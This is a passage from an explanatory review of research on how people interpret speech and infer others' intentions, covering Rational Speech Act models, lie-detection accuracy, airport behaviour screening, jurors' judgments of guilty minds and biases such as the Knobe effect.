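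When Sikos and colleagues made that comparison with 3,374 new participants, the literal listener model scored slightly higher than RSA, 0.89 against 0.87. Without the predictions of 0% and 100%, the literal listener model scored 0.61 and RSA 0.52. On the items that reasoning could solve, human listeners split almost evenly between the two objects the word fitted.

They also tabulate data from a 2015 follow-up by Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke, which used only solvable items. One typical scene had a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. A pragmatic listener should choose the green circle on hearing either "green" or "circle", because the speaker could have said "square" for the green square or "blue" for the blue circle. 64% of listeners chose the green circle after a colour word, but only 35% did after a shape word.

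Salience may explain some of the difference. Participants who didn't know the word gave the green circle 0.12, the green square 0.30 and the blue circle 0.58, so the blue circle stood out. If the listener hears "green", these priors change the calculation as follows:

Green circle: 0.12 × 1/2 = 0.06

Green square: 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10

The green circle's share is 0.06 out of 0.16, or 0.375, so the listener should now prefer the green square. The same calculation for "circle" gives the green circle 0.24. The next table compares these predictions with what people did.

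| Probability of choosing the green circle | After "green" | After "circle" |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, equal priors | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| RSA, salience priors | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Literal listener, salience priors | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Participants | 0.64 | 0.35 |

With equal priors, RSA is about right for the colour word and badly wrong for the shape word. With salience priors, it correctly predicts that listeners will do worse with the shape word, but both its predictions are too low. Raising β to 2.5 would bring them to 0.57 and 0.41, fairly close to the data. On these numbers alone, a defender of RSA could say that listeners do reason about the speaker, and that a bright blue circle sometimes distracts them.

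However, the difference remained when Sikos and colleagues used objects that were about equally salient, such as boots and mittens. In their last experiment, 61% chose the pragmatic object after a colour word and 37% after a shape word, whereas RSA with the measured priors and β at 1 predicts slightly more than half for both. That experiment also had a story in which the listener had to help defuse a bomb. Participants found the story version more engaging than the plain one, but they didn't reason about the speaker any more than before.

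The researchers suggest that the kind of word matters. People usually name an object with a noun, so "boot" sounds normal and listeners don't ask why the speaker chose it. "Blue" on its own is a slightly odd way to refer to a boot, which may prompt them to ask. The basic model doesn't distinguish nouns from adjectives.

Speakers' choice of words contained useful information that most listeners didn't use. The objects were a blue mitten, a blue boot and a green boot. When the target was the mitten, 94% of speakers used the word for its shape and only 6% said "blue". When the target was the blue boot, 32% said "blue". A listener who knew these rates and heard "blue" would therefore choose the blue boot and be right about 84% of the time, if it and the mitten were equally likely to be the target at the start. Listeners in the same experiment chose the blue boot 49% of the time.

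This removes most of the support that the 0.99 seemed to give to RSA as an account of what listeners do in this game. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, because participants had one turn with a stranger and typically spent about 12 seconds on it, whereas people who talk for longer can learn how the other person uses words.

### Saying what isn't literally true

A model of a listener who takes every statement literally is much worse at predicting how people interpret exaggeration. If a friend says that her kettle cost a thousand dollars, the literal listener believes her. The basic Rational Speech Act (RSA) model does no better, because it assumes that speakers never say anything false.

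The remedy is to make the listener uncertain about what the speaker is trying to tell him. She may want to convey the price, or only how she feels about it. Goodman and Frank describe a model that considers both:

P(meaning, topic given words) ∝ P_speaker(words given meaning, topic) × P(meaning) × P(topic)

Suppose a woman says that her kettle cost a thousand dollars. Hardly any kettle costs that much, so she is probably not reporting the price. But anyone who had paid that much would be annoyed, so the words would be a good way to convey annoyance. The listener concludes that the kettle cost more than she wanted to pay, and that she is complaining. Models of this reasoning account for nearly all the explainable variation in how people interpret exaggeration, irony and simple metaphors.

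People also hold back for the sake of politeness. In an example from *The alignment model of indirect communication*, Alex asks what Bo thought of a poem, and Bo replies that it was not bad. This tells Alex little about the poem, since "not bad" covers everything from passable to superb. To explain why Bo would say it, researchers give the speaker a second aim:

usefulness of words = φ × information + (1 − φ) × listener's pleasure − cost

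Some models of polite speech use a number, φ, to represent how much a speaker cares about informing the listener relative to pleasing him, from 1 (only informing) to 0 (only pleasing). In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) added a third aim, making a good impression. Their model predicted what people would say in awkward situations more accurately with all three aims than with any of them left out.

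Politeness makes it harder for the listener to work out the truth. Suppose that a poem is equally likely to be good or bad, and that half of the poet's friends are frank and half are kind. The frank ones say "It's great" only about a good poem, while the kind ones say it about any poem. When a friend says "It's great", the probability that the poem is good rises from a half to two-thirds, and so does the probability that the friend is one of the kind ones. Scontras and colleagues report that a model of this type can infer the speaker's aims from the words when the truth is known, or the truth when the aims are known. A poet who knows neither can't work out both from one compliment.

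The same reasoning helps explain why a speaker who wants the salt might say "Can you pass the salt?" In basic RSA, she has no reason to choose this form, because "Pass the salt" is shorter and clearer. She has a reason if she also cares about not sounding bossy. Suppose half the people who want the salt ask this way, and so does everyone who really wants to know whether the listener can reach it. If 99 diners want the salt for every one who wants to know that, the odds that the question is a request are 99 × 0.5 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

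A physiotherapist might ask a patient with an injured shoulder the same question. If only one in 20 physiotherapists in that situation wanted the salt, the probability that the question was a request would be under 3%. The likelihoods are the same as at dinner, and they favour the literal question by two to one. At dinner, the question is still probably a request because the prior probability that the speaker wants the salt is high enough to outweigh them.

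### Adjusting to the speaker

These inferences should also be stronger the more carefully the speaker chose her words. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) tested this in *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*. They showed participants three objects and a message, and told them that the sender was either an adult or a four-year-old child. For example, the message might be "red" when there was a red square and a red triangle. The sender could have sent "triangle" but had no message for "square", so "red" probably meant the square.

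Participants divided 100 points between the objects. In the first experiment, they gave the square or its equivalent an average of 70.8 points when the sender was an adult and 57.3 when it was a child. The children had supposedly been sending messages to an alien, which could have lowered the second figure. In a version with a photograph of a child and no alien, the averages were 70.7 for the adult and 62.2 for the child. In another version, which mentioned a child but had neither the alien nor the photograph, there was no clear difference. The effect is modest, and it may depend on how vividly people imagine the child.

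Mayn and colleagues describe the listener's view of the sender as a mixture:

expected speaker = λ × careful speaker + (1 − λ) × random but truthful speaker

A listener who is certain that the sender is careful (λ = 1) gives the square all the points. A listener who assumes the sender chooses words at random (λ = 0) should still give it two-thirds, because a random sender who means the square has to send "red", while one who means the triangle sends "red" only half the time. When the sender was a child, the average shares given to the square were below two-thirds. Many participants split the points equally between the two red objects, and when the researchers asked for their reasons, about 41% of those with an adult sender said they had guessed.

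Listeners also consider other things about the speaker. Mayn and colleagues cite a study in which participants interpreted prices and times more precisely when a "nerdy" character stated them than when a "chill" one did. In another study, people distrusted native speakers who said less than they should have, but were more forgiving towards speakers with a limited command of the language.

### When the listener's assumptions are wrong

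In the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, the listener assumes that the speaker is trying to help, that he knows what else she could have said, and that they share the same context. If any of these assumptions is wrong, he can calculate correctly and still misunderstand her.

Cooperation requires the speaker to be well informed as well as willing. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, gives the example of a speaker who says "Alex ate some of the cookies". There were four cookies, and before the speaker says this, Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number from zero to four. A literal listener then puts the probability that Alex ate all four at 0.25, because "some" is still true in that case. A pragmatic listener expects a speaker who knew Alex had eaten all four to say "all" four times out of five, so he lowers the probability to about 0.06. But if the speaker has seen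 only crumbs on a plate, she couldn't have said "all" with confidence, so her "some" is weaker evidence that any cookies are left.

A speaker can also be careless. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a paper on alerts in a time-critical task, points out that researchers have tested some of the more advanced speaker models only on simulated listeners. These listeners fill in whatever the speaker leaves out, without allowing for the possibility that she missed it. A person who makes the same assumption will mistake an oversight for a hint. A speaker who wants to be misread can exploit a listener who treats every choice of words as an attempt to help.

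A listener who is mistaken about what else the speaker could have said can reach the opposite conclusion to the correct one. Suppose the speaker in the first example is learning English and doesn't know the word "circle". She has to say "blue" whenever she means the blue circle, but says it only half the time when she means the blue square. When she says "blue", the probability that she means the square is therefore one-third. A listener who thinks she knows the word "circle" will still put that probability at 0.6, so he will choose the square and be wrong more often than not.

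Children sometimes seem to miss what adults imply. Adults often use "some" to imply "not all", but Goodman and Frank describe a study in which most five-year-olds accepted the statement "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all the horses had. Yet three-year-olds can make similar inferences in games where the alternatives are simple objects in front of them. One proposal is that the five-year-olds can do the reasoning but don't think of "all" as something the speaker might have said.

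If the speaker and listener don't share the same context, the listener may consider things the speaker can't have meant. Suppose a box hides the blue circle from the speaker. When she says "blue", she must mean the square, but a listener who doesn't realise the circle is hidden from her still gives it a probability of 0.4. Differences in background knowledge have a similar effect, because listeners with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same ambiguous message.

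When a remark seems odd, listeners sometimes revise their assumptions about the situation. If a witness says that some of the marbles thrown into a pool sank, the basic Rational Speech Act (RSA) model predicts that listeners will conclude that all of them did, because they strongly expect marbles to sink. Degen and two colleagues found in 2015 that people tend to infer instead that some marbles floated. Their model explains this by assuming that listeners may suspect the situation is unusual and so rely less on what they know about marbles.

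### How defenders answer the critics

Degen cites the results of Sikos and colleagues as evidence that priors matter in simple reference games, which RSA allows for and older accounts of implied meaning left out. She also describes RSA as a framework for comparing hypotheses, so the failure of one version doesn't refute the rest. Both points are fair, but neither answers the main complaint that a model without RSA's distinctive component did as well in the game that made RSA famous.

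She also considers the freedom to choose the alternatives an advantage, because researchers can try different sets and see which best matches people's judgments. For example, people find "some" a less natural way to describe two or three objects when the speaker could have used the number, and RSA predicts this once "two" and "three" are on the list. But a close fit is weaker evidence for RSA if researchers can choose the alternatives, the priors, the costs and β after seeing the data. It is more convincing when they measure these separately, as Frank and Goodman did with the priors.

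*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) also objects that a game with a few words and no grammar is very different from conversation, and that it is unclear what a literal listener has to do with the reasoning Grice described. Degen replies that most researchers use the literal listener only to start the calculation, without claiming that such people exist. She accepts that the games' small scale is a limitation, which researchers have begun to address by combining RSA with neural language models, for example to describe images and give directions.

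She also accepts that people can't do these calculations exactly when there are many possible words and meanings, and that we don't yet know how they approximate them. They may reason about the speaker only when something seems odd. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (2026) includes a model that checks whether a remark breaks one of Grice's maxims, looks for an explanation if it does, and otherwise takes the words literally. A listener like that might well reason about the speaker after hearing "blue" but not after hearing "boot".

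## How accurate are people when the answer can be checked?

To test whether people read others correctly, researchers need to know what the other person actually wanted, thought or did. Few of the experiments so far met that condition, although Qian and colleagues' study of reaching did, because the actors were in fact reaching for a particular object. Thoughts are harder to check than reaching movements, and a person who is lying tries to make the check fail.

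### Guessing what someone was thinking

Around 1990, the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to score guesses about what people are thinking during an ordinary conversation. Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) used the method to study which cues make people accurate. They describe it as an answer to the difficult problem of measuring how well two people read each other while they interact.

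Researchers film two people talking. Each person then watches the recording alone and writes down what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments. Their conversation partner, or a stranger to both, watches the same recording, paused at those moments, and guesses what that person wrote.

Independent coders compare each guess with what the person wrote and rate the match on a three- or four-point scale. Suppose a woman wrote that she was worried about missing her train. A guess that she was afraid of being late for it would get full marks, a guess that she wanted the conversation to end might get half, and a guess that she was enjoying herself would get none. Psychologists call this score empathic accuracy, although people can score well without feeling any sympathy. The score also depends on the woman remembering her thoughts and being willing to write them down.

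Contrary to what people often imagine, guessers get more of their accuracy from what the person says than from body language. This kind of mind-reading also seems to be a different skill from sensing someone's mood. In another test, viewers move a slider to show how good or bad they think the person on screen is feeling from moment to moment. When one researcher gave people both tests, their scores were unrelated.

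Knowing the person helps. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* cites a 1992 study by Stinson and Ickes in which male friends guessed each other's thoughts more accurately than strangers did. The friends' advantage probably came from what they already knew about each other, since neither similar personalities nor greater involvement in the conversation explained it. In *When Accuracy Hurts, and When It Helps*, Simpson, Oriña and Ickes (2003) used the method with married couples, filming them as they tried to resolve a problem in their marriage. But in an earlier experiment, people guessed their partner's thoughts less accurately when the partner threatened the relationship by discussing how attractive other people were.

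*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) compared how accurately romantic partners and strangers could predict another person's opinions, rather than passing thoughts. Participants predicted how the other person would respond, on a seven-point scale, to 21 statements such as "Police should use whatever force is necessary to maintain law and order". Among participants who could use any strategy they liked, the average correlation between predictions and real answers was 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers. Partners got 4.6 of the 21 answers exactly right, though they thought they had got about 13. Strangers got 3.4, and random guessing would average 3.

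### Imagining and asking

A common piece of advice for understanding other people is to imagine yourself in their position. Eyal and colleagues described several of their tests to 336 people, and about 68% expected this strategy to make guesses more accurate. The researchers then ran 25 experiments to test whether it does.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers, for example by naming an emotion from a face or posture or by spotting a fake smile. Those told to imagine the stranger's point of view did slightly worse overall than those who weren't, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was significant in only 4 of 17 comparisons and sometimes disappeared when the researchers repeated a test, so this is better evidence that imagining doesn't help than that it does harm. In the next nine experiments, most participants predicted the tastes or opinions of a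 partner or a stranger, and imagining the other person's view again didn't reliably improve accuracy.

In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's responses to 20 statements. Some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. A new group instead spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. This group heard the answers in words and still had to predict the numbers their partner would choose.

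| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who had asked about everything got about twice as many answers right as those who had only imagined the answers. This is hardly surprising, since they had already heard the answers, but it is more surprising that they were hardly more confident.

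Predictors who asked their partners got new evidence, while those who imagined their partners' views only reconsidered what they already believed. Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed, because the study used largely unrelated opinions. Imagining can make people rely less on their own opinions, but those opinions are often useful evidence about a partner. In a 1987 study of married couples, spouses would have been more accurate if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them about everything.

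Seeing what the other person sees is another way to get new evidence. People predicted a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures much more accurately when they looked at the pictures than when they watched the stranger's face. But they overestimated how much they had learned from the face.

### Telling lies from truths

Asking helps only if the other person is willing to tell the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers and reports on how well people can tell when someone is lying. In total, 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 people. In a typical study, 41 judges each heard 16 people make one statement, lasting a little under a minute, and decided whether each statement was true. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would score 50%.

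The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe people and called about 56% of all statements true. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias.

The average d′ was 0.24, compared with 1.8 for the locksmith. A locksmith with a d′ of 0.24 who caught the same 4 of the 10 burglars would wrongly suspect about 310 honest customers instead of 20. People judged about 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths to be lies, so a verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If a statement was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, that verdict raises the probability of a lie from 50% to about 55%.

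Bond and DePaulo point out that the ability looks respectable by another measure. The average difference between how judges treated lies and truths was about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. This shows that people can detect lies slightly better than chance, but an effect that is large for social psychology can still be too small for anyone to rely on a single verdict.

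There was no sign that experts were more accurate than other people in the 19 studies that gave both groups the same statements to judge. The experts in this research included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. Across the wider set of studies, experts were somewhat less inclined to believe people, but that doesn't improve their ability to tell lies from truths. Similarly, in studies where people caught more of the lies, they usually recognised fewer of the truths.

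Judges who could only see the speaker scored 50.5%, about what guessing would give. Those who could only hear the speaker scored 53%, and those who could do both scored 54%. People who read a transcript did about as well as those who watched and listened, which fits the finding that empathic accuracy depends mostly on words. Seeing the speaker could even mislead judges. In studies with video only, they believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to want to be believed, but only 47% of those who did. Speakers who had such a reason looked less honest whether or not they were lying.

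A few studies reported much higher scores, up to 73%, and others reported scores as low as 31%. These extreme results came mostly from studies with few judgments, where chance has more influence. Scores were closer to 54% in studies with more judgments.

### Weak cues and the accuracy ceiling

People may score 54% because they look for the wrong signs of lying, or because the signs are too weak for anyone to do much better. To distinguish between these explanations, *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared the behaviour that makes people seem dishonest with the behaviour that actually accompanies lying.

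People say they detect lies by noticing when someone avoids eye contact, but eye contact correlated only weakly with their judgments of who was lying (−0.15). They were much more likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). The cues that made people seem dishonest also overlapped considerably with those that distinguished liars from truth-tellers, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that their accuracy is low mainly because the cues are weak.

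Weak cues limit how accurate a judge can be. Suppose that 20% of liars hesitate before answering and 10% of truth-tellers do, and that a judge hears 100 of each with nothing else to go on. The best rule is to call everyone who hesitates a liar and believe everyone else. This catches 20 liars and correctly clears 90 truth-tellers, so the judge is right about 110 people out of 200, or 55%. Even an experienced and intelligent judge can't do better with that evidence, because most liars don't hesitate, although hesitation is twice as common among them.

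More cues would raise the best possible score, but slowly. With two independent cues of the same strength it is 58.5%, and with ten it is about 68%. Real cues often occur together, as fidgeting and a shaky voice might, and a second cue that usually comes with the first adds little.

People can also score low when the evidence is good. In the word game that Sikos and colleagues studied, the speakers' choice of words was useful evidence, but most listeners didn't use it. Teaching listeners how speakers choose words might therefore help a lot. For lie detection, Hartwig and Bond think that teaching people the signs of lying will achieve less than finding ways to make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently. Catching people unprepared may be one way to do this. In experiments that varied preparation time, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers had none.

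### Laboratory lies and real ones

Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy rarely moves far from 50%, even in studies of murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies during criminal interrogations. These studies matter because a student who lies about a film for an experiment has little to fear, while a real criminal might give himself away under the strain. Bond and DePaulo's evidence on motivation is mixed. Within experiments that varied motivation, lies were slightly easier to detect when the speaker had a reason to succeed, but a comparison across all the studies showed no such difference.

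Bond and DePaulo have a different reservation, which seems more serious, that the experiments remove most of the evidence people use to catch liars in ordinary life. A judge in the laboratory hears one short statement and has to decide on the spot, without knowing what the speaker stands to gain or being able to check the story. People who were asked how they had discovered a real lie rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved while telling it. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or someone else.

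The experiments also make everyone lie, including people who hardly ever do. This removes another clue, since some people lie much more than others and their acquaintances may know it. But asking people to judge every statement probably makes them more suspicious than usual. In ordinary conversation, most people accept what they hear without thinking about whether it is true.

The 54% figure therefore applies to judging a stranger by manner and words alone. Someone who can check a bank statement or phone a witness may do much better. But some jobs require people to judge strangers quickly, with little evidence besides their behaviour.

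### Watching passengers at airports

In the financial year 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began deploying officers in airports to identify dangerous passengers by looking for behaviour that might indicate stress, fear or deception. By late 2013, the programme had cost about $900 million, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

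GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) concluded from four reviews of more than 400 studies that people who rely on behaviour detect deception no better than chance or only slightly better. The Department of Homeland Security studied the airport behaviour-screening programme in 2011, but GAO found problems with the study's methods that limited its usefulness. The rate at which officers referred passengers for further checks also varied, which raised questions about how they were using the list of suspicious behaviours. If officers apply different criteria, whether a nervous passenger is stopped may depend on which officer sees them.

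The TSA later revised its list to 36 behaviours. In a second review, *Aviation Security* (2017), GAO looked for original research supporting each behaviour and found no valid evidence for 28 of them. A broader GAO report noted that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of its checkpoint screening and explosives detection dogs, but not of behaviour detection.

These reviews show that the TSA spent years on the programme without good evidence that it worked. They don't give the officers an accuracy score like 54%, or prove that no officer ever spotted a real threat. Measuring the officers' accuracy directly would be difficult because attackers are so rare, and because it would require knowing the intentions of the passengers the officers let through.

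### Sorting guilty minds

Jurors usually have more time and evidence than an airport officer, but they may have to make a finer judgment. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law in most US states, distinguishes four guilty states of mind. A person acts purposely if they want the harm and knowingly if they are practically certain it will happen. They act recklessly if they consciously ignore a substantial risk, and negligently if they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

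*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the distinction with a man who wants to shoot a bird. If he fires over someone's head and kills that person by mistake, he is reckless. If he fires through the person to hit the bird, he kills knowingly, even though he wanted only the bird. Bob likewise knowingly destroyed Alice's car when he burned down his garage.

The researchers wrote 150 short stories about a man called John who causes some harm. In one group of stories, he drops planks on a bicycle trail and two cyclists crash. Only the sentence describing his state of mind changes between versions. Each of 201 people read 30 stories, with the legal definitions in front of them, and chose which of five categories fitted John, the fifth being that he was blameless. Random choices would be right 20% of the time.

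| John's state of mind | What the story tells the reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | He wants the harm | 78% |
| Knowing | He is practically certain of the harm but has another aim | 50% |
| Reckless | He knows there is a substantial risk and goes ahead | 40% |
| Negligent | He is careless and doesn't notice the risk | 48% |
| Blameless | He is as careful as he could be | 88% |

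John is fictional, so the correct answer is the category the researchers intended. Nine criminal law professors sorted all the stories and agreed with the researchers 84% of the time, so the stories were reasonably clear to experts. Lay readers averaged about 61%. They sorted the two extreme categories well but did poorly on those in between.

In separate experiments, people deciding how severely to punish John generally punished knowing and reckless acts about equally, and reading the legal definitions made little difference. This matters most in homicide cases, where a knowing killing can bring decades in prison while a reckless one may bring only probation.

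These stories make one part of a juror's job too easy because they reveal what John was thinking. No witness can testify that a defendant was consciously aware of a substantial risk. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) gave readers only the circumstances. In one story, John's uncle, who is said to spend time with drug dealers, asks him to take a duffel bag across the border. The uncle winks and says it's just coffee. John takes $100 for the job and puts the bag in his car without opening it, and border agents find cocaine inside. In another version, he opens the bag first, sees the cocaine and nods.

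With little or no training, readers sorted these stories largely as the law expects. This result looks more encouraging than the earlier study's, but Ginther and colleagues had changed both the question and the evidence. They asked whether John knew a fact, such as what was in the bag, whereas the earlier stories were mostly about whether he foresaw a harm. A story can show whether someone has looked inside a bag more easily than how likely he thought an accident was. The researchers had also chosen details to suit each category, and evidence in a real trial may fit the categories much less neatly.

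### Where people do better

People are more accurate when there are only a few things the other person could be trying to do. Choosing between 18 objects on a table is much easier than guessing what a stranger is thinking with no list to choose from. Sorting stories into five categories is also easier when the categories are very different, as the results for purposeful and blameless acts show.

Seeing what limits the other person's choices, such as a wall with a gap in it, also helps if different goals would lead to different movements. In the study by Qian and colleagues, viewers could clearly see the transparent barrier but it didn't help them, perhaps because a hand that has to get past it starts out in much the same way whichever object it is reaching for.

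Familiarity gives people information that strangers don't have, as it did for the friends in Stinson and Ickes's study. Even a little familiarity can help people detect lies. In experiments that tested this, judges scored 56% if they had already seen or heard the speaker and 52% if they had not. But judges are also more inclined to believe people they have met before, which a liar can exploit.

Perhaps the greatest advantage is that the other person has no reason to hide anything. A dinner guest who wants the salt will make this obvious, and will ask again if the listener misunderstands. A burglar at the locksmith's counter will choose words that hide his purpose. Asking about marks was strong evidence only because burglars did it much more often than honest customers. If burglars learn that the question arouses suspicion and stop asking it, only honest customers worried about their paintwork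 will still ask.

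## Which mistakes do people make systematically?

A bias is a tendency to err in one direction rather than at random, as people do when they believe too many liars. Psychologists have described several biases in how people interpret actions and messages, but they still disagree about which of them are really mistakes. Some think people neglect evidence they ought to use. Others think people reason sensibly from what usually happens, and look foolish only because experimenters put them in unusual situations.

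Many well-known findings in psychology have also failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) retested 28 such findings with 15,305 people around the world, and only about half held up. Its two largest effects were both biases in judging other people's minds. The usual measure of such effects is d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.4 is already respectable in social psychology.

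### Taking an assigned essay at face value

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave American students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked what its author really thought. Some students read that the author had chosen his side freely, and others that an exam question had assigned it. Both groups rated his attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The students' own attitudes averaged about 32.

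| | Essay defends Castro | Essay attacks Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The gap was half as large when the author had no choice, so the students made some allowance for the exam question. But if an author's obedience is no evidence of his views, there should have been no gap. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a matching attitude from behaviour that the situation explains.

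The students might have missed the instruction, so Jones and Harris ran a second experiment, in which the author was a college debater whose team adviser had picked his side. The gap again halved but did not disappear, even though students who read an assigned defence of Castro agreed that its author had very little choice. Some students first had to write an assigned essay themselves, which made no consistent difference to their ratings.

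People infer a writer's views from an essay even when they know that someone else assigned the position, and this effect has replicated very well. Klein and colleagues tested it with essays about the death penalty and 7,197 participants. On a scale from 1 to 15, participants put the writer's support at 11.0 if the essay was in favour and 4.5 if it was against (d = 1.82). An earlier study had found a much smaller effect among Japanese students than among American ones, but in the replication the effect was about the same size in Western, industrialised samples as in the others.

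Jones and Harris themselves suggested in the students' defence that an essay written to order can still be evidence of its writer's views. Suppose half of Castro's admirers could write a persuasive essay in his favour, but only a quarter of his critics could. A persuasive essay then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If one student in ten admires Castro, such an essay raises the probability that its writer does from 10% to 18%, even though the writer had no choice of side.

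The replication partly supports this defence, because the effect was stronger among participants who found the essay persuasive. The original study also included essays that gave little sign of a strong attitude, but Klein and colleagues left these out, so their d of 1.82 applies only to fairly convincing essays. However, Jones and Harris found the effect again in a third experiment, which used speeches about racial segregation and gave the speaker a list of ready-made arguments.

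In one of Jones and Harris's results, the students' judgments are harder to defend. Some debaters had been told to attack Castro but wrote a balanced essay instead. Disobeying an order is much better evidence of someone's views than obeying one, so these debaters should have seemed to admire Castro. Students gave them average ratings of 42 and 39 in two groups, about the same as debaters who had defended Castro on request. Jones and Harris concluded that people do consider the situation but perhaps give it too little weight. They couldn't measure how far the students were from the truth, because the debaters and their attitudes were invented.

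### Harming on purpose and helping by accident

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. In one version of the story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make money. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the second version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

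Of the people who read a story in which a chairman harmed the environment, 82% said that he had harmed it intentionally. Only 23% of those who read a version in which he helped the environment said that he had helped it intentionally. A story about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether his order puts soldiers into the line of fire or takes them out of it gave similar figures, 77% and 30%. Klein and colleagues repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people and found a larger effect than the original study (d = 1.75, compared with 1.45).

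This pattern doesn't fit either of the usual definitions of intention. The chairman intended neither the harm nor the help under the narrow definition, which leaves out side effects, and he intended both under the Rome Statute's definition.

Knobe argues that people's idea of acting intentionally is partly moral. His participants blamed the agents heavily for the harm (4.8 out of 6) but gave them little praise for the help (1.4), and those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional. On this view, people who say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally are using the word in its ordinary sense and aren't mistaken about what he was thinking.

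*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, describes other explanations that don't involve the concept of intentional action. One is that "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse, so people who want to condemn him say that he did. A 2021 study seemed to show that the effect disappears without that pressure. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler examined that claim in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* and were not convinced.

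In 2010 the psychologists Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo offered a third explanation, that people are making a sensible inference. Most people would hesitate to harm the environment, so someone who goes ahead anyway reveals something about his priorities. Going ahead with a programme that happens to help reveals very little, because almost anyone would do it. A detour is better evidence of a goal than a short cut for the same reason. Their explanation also accounts for why the effect occurs with norms that have nothing to do with morality. But the chairman says in both versions that he doesn't care, which leaves an onlooker with little to infer.

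Moral disapproval doesn't always make an act seem more intentional. In a small study, people thought a music-video director was acting more intentionally in encouraging couples to kiss when the couples were gay men. The researchers took this as a sign of unspoken disapproval. Klein and colleagues later found no such difference among 7,117 people.

Calling the harm intentional would be a mistake in the ordinary sense if it led people to wrong predictions, such as that the chairman would look for another way to pollute if the programme fell through. Walmsley and O'Madagain tested such predictions in *The 'Worst Motive' Fallacy*. In one story, a politician hires an engineer both because he needs a job and because she wants him to send messages that will trick her opponent's supporters into voting on the wrong day. He refuses to send them. She can now give him honest work or hire a hacker to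 mislead the voters, and readers predict which she will do.

In one study of 323 participants, the worse people thought a motive was, the more they expected someone else to act on it, although they tended to say that they would do the opposite themselves. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single study and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The prediction also may not be a fallacy, because participants weren't told which motive in the story was stronger, and someone who is prepared to cheat in an election may want to win very badly.

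### Seeing accidents as deliberate

People may also see an intention where there was none. In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) proposed that people initially take every action to be deliberate and need further thought to recognise an accident. She showed participants sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and asked whether the person had done it on purpose. Those who had to answer quickly said yes more often. Other participants described the same actions in their own words and tended to treat them as deliberate, even those that are usually accidents, such as breaking a vase.

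The evidence since then is mixed. *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow, 2012) found that time pressure made no difference. Participants also responded faster to accidental actions than to deliberate ones, whereas Rosset's theory predicts slower responses to accidents.

Other researchers have used films, to avoid relying on how a sentence is worded. In a 2014 experiment, participants watched a finger strapped to a key move down, and said whether the person had pressed the key or a device had pulled the finger. The device had pulled it every time, but participants more often said the person had pressed the key. In *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues showed new films to 42 participants. They were more likely to call the movement intentional if the finger was bent, as it would be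 to press a button, than if it was straight. The researchers concluded that people weigh cues like this one and don't automatically assume an intention.

When the evidence is poor, it is reasonable to lean towards seeing a movement as intended, because people nearly always move their own fingers. Suppose that nine out of ten such movements are deliberate, and that what a film shows is three times as likely if a machine pulled the finger. The odds that the person pressed the key are still 9 to 3, a probability of 75%. The prior should also depend on who is acting. Klein and colleagues found that people thought a man who knocked over a tray of glasses had acted more intentionally than a baby who did the same, which is sensible even if both were probably accidents.

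This defence works better for everyday life than for the experiment, where participants knew that a machine sometimes pulled the finger. But they didn't know how often, so they had no better estimate to use in place of their usual expectations.

### Expecting hostility

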